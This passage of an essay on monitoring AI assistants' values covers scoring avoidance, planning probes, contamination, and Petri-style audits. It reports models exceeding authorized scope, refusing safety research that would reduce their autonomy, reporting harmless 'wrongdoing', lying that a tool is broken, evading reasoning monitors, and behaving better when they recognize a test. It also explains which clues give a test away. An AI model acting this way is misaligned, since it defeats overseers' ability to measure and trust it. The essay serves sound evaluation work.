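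- Knowing which situations are easy narrows this range. The shared group contains all 50 easy occasions, with 48 passes, and 10 hard ones with anywhere from 0 to 10 passes. Version A's rate is therefore between 80% and 97%.

Version B's 90% falls within both ranges, so there is no good evidence that the versions act differently when tested. The calculation assumes that version A would be tested in every case where version B would be, which is reasonable here because version A avoided nothing.

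People who monitor AI have an advantage over doctors, because they can send the same opening message to both versions of a model. They should send each message several times, since a version may avoid a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. Testing for avoidance that develops over several turns also requires someone to play the user, who may react differently from the original user.

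Shared situations are a poor basis for a long trend line. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns that the group of patients who would survive under either treatment can change during a study. Similarly, if version C avoids still more questions, it will share fewer and probably easier situations with version B than B shares with version A. Comparing only shared situations also leaves out the 40 avoided questions, which may matter most to a user with a weak business plan.

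### Is avoidance a pass, a fail or a separate result?

The monitor can also score avoidance itself as a pass or a fail. Version B then gets 54% if avoidance is a fail and 94% if it is a pass, and the monitor doesn't have to guess what it would have said. ICH calls this a composite strategy. For example, a trial can count a patient who stops treatment because of side effects as not successfully treated. The drawback is that one number then mixes two effects, as *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes for trials with deaths. A score of 54% doesn't show whether version B gave 46 dishonest answers or gave 6 and avoided 40 questions.

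For harmlessness, there is a good case for counting avoidance as a pass when the value only forbids something. If a user starts describing a plan to track a partner and the assistant turns the conversation to the relationship, the user gets no help with spying. But avoidance can also cause harm, as when an assistant changes the subject after a user hints at suicide and fails someone who needed support. Silent redirection also has a drawback when the request really is dangerous, since users generally prefer refusals that give reasons and offer alternatives, according to research cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

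An assistant that gives no opinion on the plan could be given a pass for honesty because it has told no lie. This argument is convincing when the assistant openly says that it would rather not judge. But it could also be given a fail, because the owner may leave believing that the assistant saw nothing wrong. The argument for a fail is stronger than the argument for a pass if the assistant had already noticed a serious flaw, but a monitor often can't tell whether it had.

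Recording avoidance as a separate result is the best default, because always counting it as a pass or always counting it as a failure creates a bad incentive. If it always passes, a version that avoids every question never fails, and if it always fails, developers have a reason to make the assistant engage with requests it should turn down. The monitor can keep the code "not applicable", add a note that the assistant avoided the question, and publish the number of avoided cases next to the pass rate. ICH similarly asks for trial reports to include the number and timing of such events in each treatment group. Two figures don't produce a simple ranking, but anyone who needs one can decide in advance how avoidance counts for each value.

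That decision has to be separate for each value, because the same evasion can pass on one value and fail on another. For example, an assistant that falsely claims its search tool is broken to avoid helping someone track a partner passes on harmlessness but fails on honesty.

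## Testing what ordinary use leaves untested

When ordinary conversations rarely test a value, a monitor can use a probe, which is an interaction designed to test that value. For example, the monitor might corrupt a file and then ask the AI to summarize it.

### How many probes to plan for

With probes, a monitor can collect in an afternoon the 299 straight passes that put a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Ordinary use supplies that many occasions much more slowly, especially for rare values:

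| Occasion rate | Ordinary conversations needed | Time at 1,000 conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 3,000 | 3 months |
| 4% | About 7,500 | 7.5 months |
| 0.1% | About 299,000 | 25 years |

A plan that tolerates no failures is harsh on good systems. An assistant that fails only once in 1,000 occasions still has about a one in four chance of failing at least one of 299 probes. Allowing a failure or two takes more probes but makes this less likely:

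| Failures allowed | Probes needed | Chance that an assistant failing once in 1,000 meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The monitor has to choose a row before starting. Extending a planned run of 299 to 473 after seeing a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

The probes also need to differ from one another, because new questions add more information than repeats of old ones. Suppose a monitor writes 30 questions and asks each one 10 times. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Even if every answer passes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

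The content of the probes should depend on their purpose. To estimate how the assistant behaves in ordinary use, the monitor can copy the opening messages of real occasions, in the proportions users send them. To fill a gap, the monitor should concentrate on the kinds of occasion that have no verdicts. In the earlier partial-pooling example, nobody had asked for feedback on a poem, so the estimate of 90% had an interval from 66% to 99.7%. If the assistant then passed 54 of 60 poem probes, the estimate would still be 90%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 82% to 96%.

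Probe results should be recorded in their own column, separate from results from ordinary use. If 40 of a month's 1,000 conversations tested honesty, adding 300 honesty probes would raise the apparent share that did from 4% to 26%, and the pass rate would mostly reflect the probes.

### Repeating the same probes

A fixed set of probes repeated every month works like Kaplan's drift instrument, but the probes may end up in the training data. A developer may collect them from a public website, or from the monitor's own conversations if the service trains on those. Engineers may also train a model directly on the cases it failed. The pass rate on the probes then rises, whether or not the assistant behaves better elsewhere.

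OpenAI faced this problem when testing ability. Its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark about exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its advantage didn't depend on the old questions.

A monitor can keep a fixed core of test questions and write a fresh batch to the same specification each period. Suppose the old version of an assistant passes 85% of the core and 85% of the fresh batch, while the new version passes 96% of the core and 86% of the fresh batch. The new version has probably learned the core questions. The monitor needs to run the old version on the fresh batch too, because the new questions might be harder than the core.

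Training on a closely related situation is harder to detect than a leaked question. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its authorized scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public release, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test (one that plants a tempting opportunity to misbehave) related to training. OpenAI also warned in the revision that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A monitor should likewise record when each probe was built and when the model was trained.

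### Testing both sides of a value

An assistant that refuses everything passes every harmful request. To catch this, each dangerous request needs a harmless counterpart that looks similar. A user might ask how to read a partner's messages secretly, and another might ask how to transfer their own messages to a new phone. Here are three imaginary assistants:

| | Dangerous requests handled safely | Harmless counterparts answered |
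|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Helps with everything | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Tells the requests apart | 94 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

On the first column alone, the useless assistant wins.

Honesty probes also need counterparts, because an assistant that always claims it couldn't open the file would pass every missing-file probe. Half of the files should therefore open normally. For autonomy, a monitor can pair users who want help thinking through a decision with users who have already decided and only want a letter drafted. An assistant that keeps asking the second group what matters most to them fails to respect their choice.

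The report should give both rates, because averaging them gives 50% for each of the first two assistants, although one endangers people and the other only frustrates them. Bounding each failure rate below 1% takes 299 probes without a failure on each side, or 598 in total.

### The prime-number dispute of 2023

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. On one task, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that the model had lost ability.

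Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried composite numbers (those with smaller factors), they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither habit requires any arithmetic, but a test made only of primes gives the first nearly full marks and the second almost none:

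| Habit | Score on primes | Score on composites | Score on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The test included no composite numbers, so a change in the model's habit looked like a loss of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model's behavior can change a great deal while its capability stays the same.

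Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. Always answering "prime" would have scored 50%, so the March version did better than it would have by giving the same answer every time. The revised test therefore supports a real decline on these prompts, which the team partly attributed to the June model being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The original figures still greatly exaggerated that decline.

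### A ready-made set of items

Writing two-sided probes for many tendencies takes a lot of work. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released a battery of 8,376 multiple-choice items covering 28 propensities, their word for tendencies such as risk aversion, cooperativeness and the need for power. Each item is designed to test just one.

The scale for each propensity runs from −3 to +3, and both extremes cause mistakes. In one example from the cooperativeness rubric, a system and a partner have to process a batch of files. The best split is 50 files each, but an overly cooperative system would take 90 to spare its partner and risk crashing. In another example, a system can build software that connects to a partner's with no downside, but an uncooperative system would build closed software instead.

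Every item in the battery has one option that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason. The third option helps distinguish a biased system from a confused one. Each item also has an intended interval, as in the earlier model of tendencies, so only a system at the extreme of −3 should get an item marked [−2, +3] wrong.

GPT-4o wrote the items, and GPT-5.1 then read each one and estimated its interval without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the battery uses only six intervals, in equal numbers. A rater who always answered [−2, +2] without reading the items would be within one level at both ends on four of the six, or 67% of items. Always choosing the same one of the six would give 17%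 exact agreement.

Agreement also varied by propensity. It was exact for 62.1% of cooperativeness items but only 6.2% of psychopathy items. For universalism, which concerns the welfare of all people, agreement was within one level for barely half of the items.

The exercise checks only whether two models interpret the same rubrics alike, and Romero and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to compare them with. They also rated each item only against its own rubric, so nobody has yet confirmed that an item about cooperation doesn't also test, for example, risk aversion. A monitor could check this by rating a sample of items against several other rubrics. If an item tests only one propensity, its ratings against the other rubrics should be unlimited intervals.

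### How Petri creates occasions

Multiple-choice items can't show how an assistant acts over a long conversation. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that improvises such conversations. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

In Petri, an auditor model tests a target model and a judge model scores the result, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes. The auditor starts from a seed, a short paragraph describing a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. It invents the user, writes the target's instructions, and talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. It can also simulate tools, or roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions. Petri includes more than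 170 seeds, and people running it can write their own.

This makes two-sided testing fairly easy. When Anthropic used Petri to study whether models report wrongdoing by a fictional employer, it also tried versions in which the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Some models still tried to report it, which a test with only serious crimes would have missed.

The auditor improvises, so two runs of the same seed can differ considerably. Measuring a single behavior month after month therefore calls for Petri Bloom, a companion tool that Meridian Labs recommends for reproducible measurement, or at least for using the same auditor, seeds and judge each time.

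### What a score of 1 can mean

On most of Petri's dimensions, 1 is the best score. An older page of its documentation, *Scorer*, gives an example scale for power-seeking on which 1 means "no power-seeking" and 10 means active attempts to acquire power. The scale has no "not applicable" option, so a target that turned down an offer of administrator access and a target that spent the whole conversation sorting a table would both score 1.

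A score of 1 can mean that the target resisted a temptation or that it never faced one. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge writes a justification only for scores above 1. The summary may mention a temptation that the target resisted, but it doesn't always, so a reader has to open the transcript to be sure which happened.

Seeds that give a model no chance to misbehave get low scores by default, which pulls down its average. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on every target. If 10 of them offered a chance to seize power, and a target scored 7 on each of those and 1 on the rest, its average would be 1.3. If 40 seeds offered that chance, the same behavior would produce an average of 2.3. Anthropic acknowledges that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit the behavior, and calls that number largely arbitrary. It advises readers to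 compare models with one another instead. This helps because every model gets the same seeds, but the auditor may still tempt one model more strongly than another.

The older list of dimensions includes one for whether the auditor put the target in a high-stakes setting. It helps that this dimension describes the situation rather than the reply, but a high-stakes setting doesn't necessarily give the target an opportunity to deceive someone. Since Petri accepts custom dimensions, a monitor could add one for each value that rates how clear an opportunity the target had to act against it. A separate judge should score this mainly from the auditor's side of the conversation, so that an opportunity still counts if the target never mentions it. The monitor would then average the scores from only the transcripts with a real opportunity.

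### When the audit itself fails

Four of Petri's dimensions assess the quality of the test, and Meridian Labs advises checking them before any others. They fit the codes used for ordinary conversations like this:

| Dimension | What it detects | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `auditor_failure` | The auditor didn't set up a coherent scenario | Code the target's values "unscored" and rerun |
| `stuck_in_loops` | The conversation became repetitive and may never have reached the crucial point | Code "unscored" and rerun if the temptation never came |
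| `eval_awareness` | The target recognized the test | Keep the verdict, but mark it |
| `scenario_realism` | The situation was implausible (here a low score is bad) | Rewrite the scenario before relying on the result |

The documentation recommends dropping or rerunning samples where the audit failed, after reading the transcript to confirm the failure. Rerunning is better, because dropping samples can bias a comparison. If one model's evasive answers cause most of the loops, the remaining transcripts are a selected group, much like conversations in ordinary use. Each model's number of failed audits should therefore appear next to its scores.

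Rollbacks complicate the count further. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The auditor often rolled back the conversation when a model refused or remarked that it was being tested. Suppose a model mentions the test in its first two attempts but not in its third. It is counted as recognizing the test if any attempt is enough, but not if only the last attempt counts, and averaging across attempts gives 67%. The team reports all three measures.

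They found no confirmed sabotage, and every flagged case they reviewed by hand was a false alarm. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research, especially when the work would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it leaves untested whether the model would have done the work honestly if it had accepted. The result is therefore stronger for the scenarios in which the models agreed to do the research.

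### Making a test look real

Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment that can reveal a test, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, from clues in the task itself. For example, few assistants are ever asked to help make their successors less likely to resist shutdown, so the request is suspicious no matter how well the auditor plays the user.

The team made the environment more realistic by imitating the tools and instructions of a real coding assistant. When they ran everyday tasks in it, the models could barely tell the transcripts from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did, evidently because the tasks themselves were suspicious.

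For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways of removing clues. A classifier checked each of the auditor's turns and asked for a rewrite if it seemed implausible, and researchers rewrote the seeds with more concrete background and subtler temptations. On Claude models, the median reduction in the rate of recognized tests was:

| Change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds only | 21.7% |
| Classifier only | 37.2% |
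| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognized 30% of tests would still recognize about 16% with both changes. They also cover only cases where the model stated its suspicion. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall too but has no concrete evidence of how much.

Several models showed less unprompted initiative under the new, more realistic tests, meaning that they took fewer drastic actions nobody had requested. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was likely because the temptations now came later and among mundane material, and some models never noticed them. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore a rise in untested cases, which a score of 1 does not show.

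The classifier is now optional and off by default, so anyone comparing Petri results should check whether both runs used it. A newer add-on, Dish, runs tests with the model's real instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic has also proposed measuring realism by showing a judge a test transcript and a real one, then recording how often the judge mistakes the test for the real one.

### Does a recognized test count?

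Models recognize many tests. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, two models from 2025 raised the possibility, unprompted, that they were being tested. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognized tests without mentioning it, and that we should read similar alignment scores from a more aware model as a decline in alignment.

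Recognition of a test matters most if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one sentence to a coding task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% without the sentence and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it shows that recognition can affect one model much more than another. Fable 5.2's tendency to take this shortcut was largely what Lewis would call finkish, since it mostly disappeared when the model was told it was being tested.

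A test that a model recognizes can still test its values, because the model still has an occasion to act on them or fail to. If a file doesn't open, a confident summary of it is false whether a customer or a researcher reads it. Meridian Labs warns that a target with a high awareness score was performing rather than acting naturally. That fits Fable 5.2 in this experiment but seems too strong for Fable 5.1, whose conduct barely changed.

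Souly and colleagues offer a different defense of tests in which the task itself gives the model clues that it is being tested. If the same request would make the model equally suspicious in real use, its behavior in the test is still a reasonable guide to how it would behave there. This defense works for tasks that occur outside tests, but not for clues such as fake tool output, which real users never supply.

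How much a test result shows also depends on the value being tested. A model that believes a scenario is fictional may help an imaginary stalker because it thinks nobody can get hurt. That failure is weaker evidence about harmlessness than the same failure with a user the model took to be real. A failure of honesty is more troubling when the model recognized the test, because it deceived someone even while expecting scrutiny. For any value, passing a recognized test is usually weaker evidence than passing an unrecognized one, because the model had an extra reason to behave.

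The most useful record keeps the verdict and marks the test as recognized. Suppose two versions of an assistant each face 200 probes:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized probes passed | 78 of 80 | 156 of 160 |
| Other probes passed | 96 of 120 | 32 of 40 |
| Overall pass rate | 87% | 94% |

Both versions pass 97.5% of the probes they recognize and 80% of the others. The overall pass rate rises by 7 points only because the newer version recognizes more probes. Deleting the recognized probes would also be risky, because models may recognize the hardest ones most easily, and the remaining set would then be easier.

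Such a table can count only the recognition that a model reveals. OpenAI calls reasoning about oversight or rewards outside the scenario "metagaming" and cautions that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning. The newer version may therefore have recognized some of the 40 apparently unrecognized probes without revealing it.

A monitor can get some independent evidence of whether a model behaves better when told it is being tested by running each probe twice, once as written and once with a sentence announcing the test. A large difference shows that it does. A small difference is ambiguous, because the announcement may not affect the model's behavior, or the model may have already recognized the unannounced probe as a test. Comparing the unannounced probes with similar cases from ordinary use, if there are enough of them, can help distinguish these two explanations.
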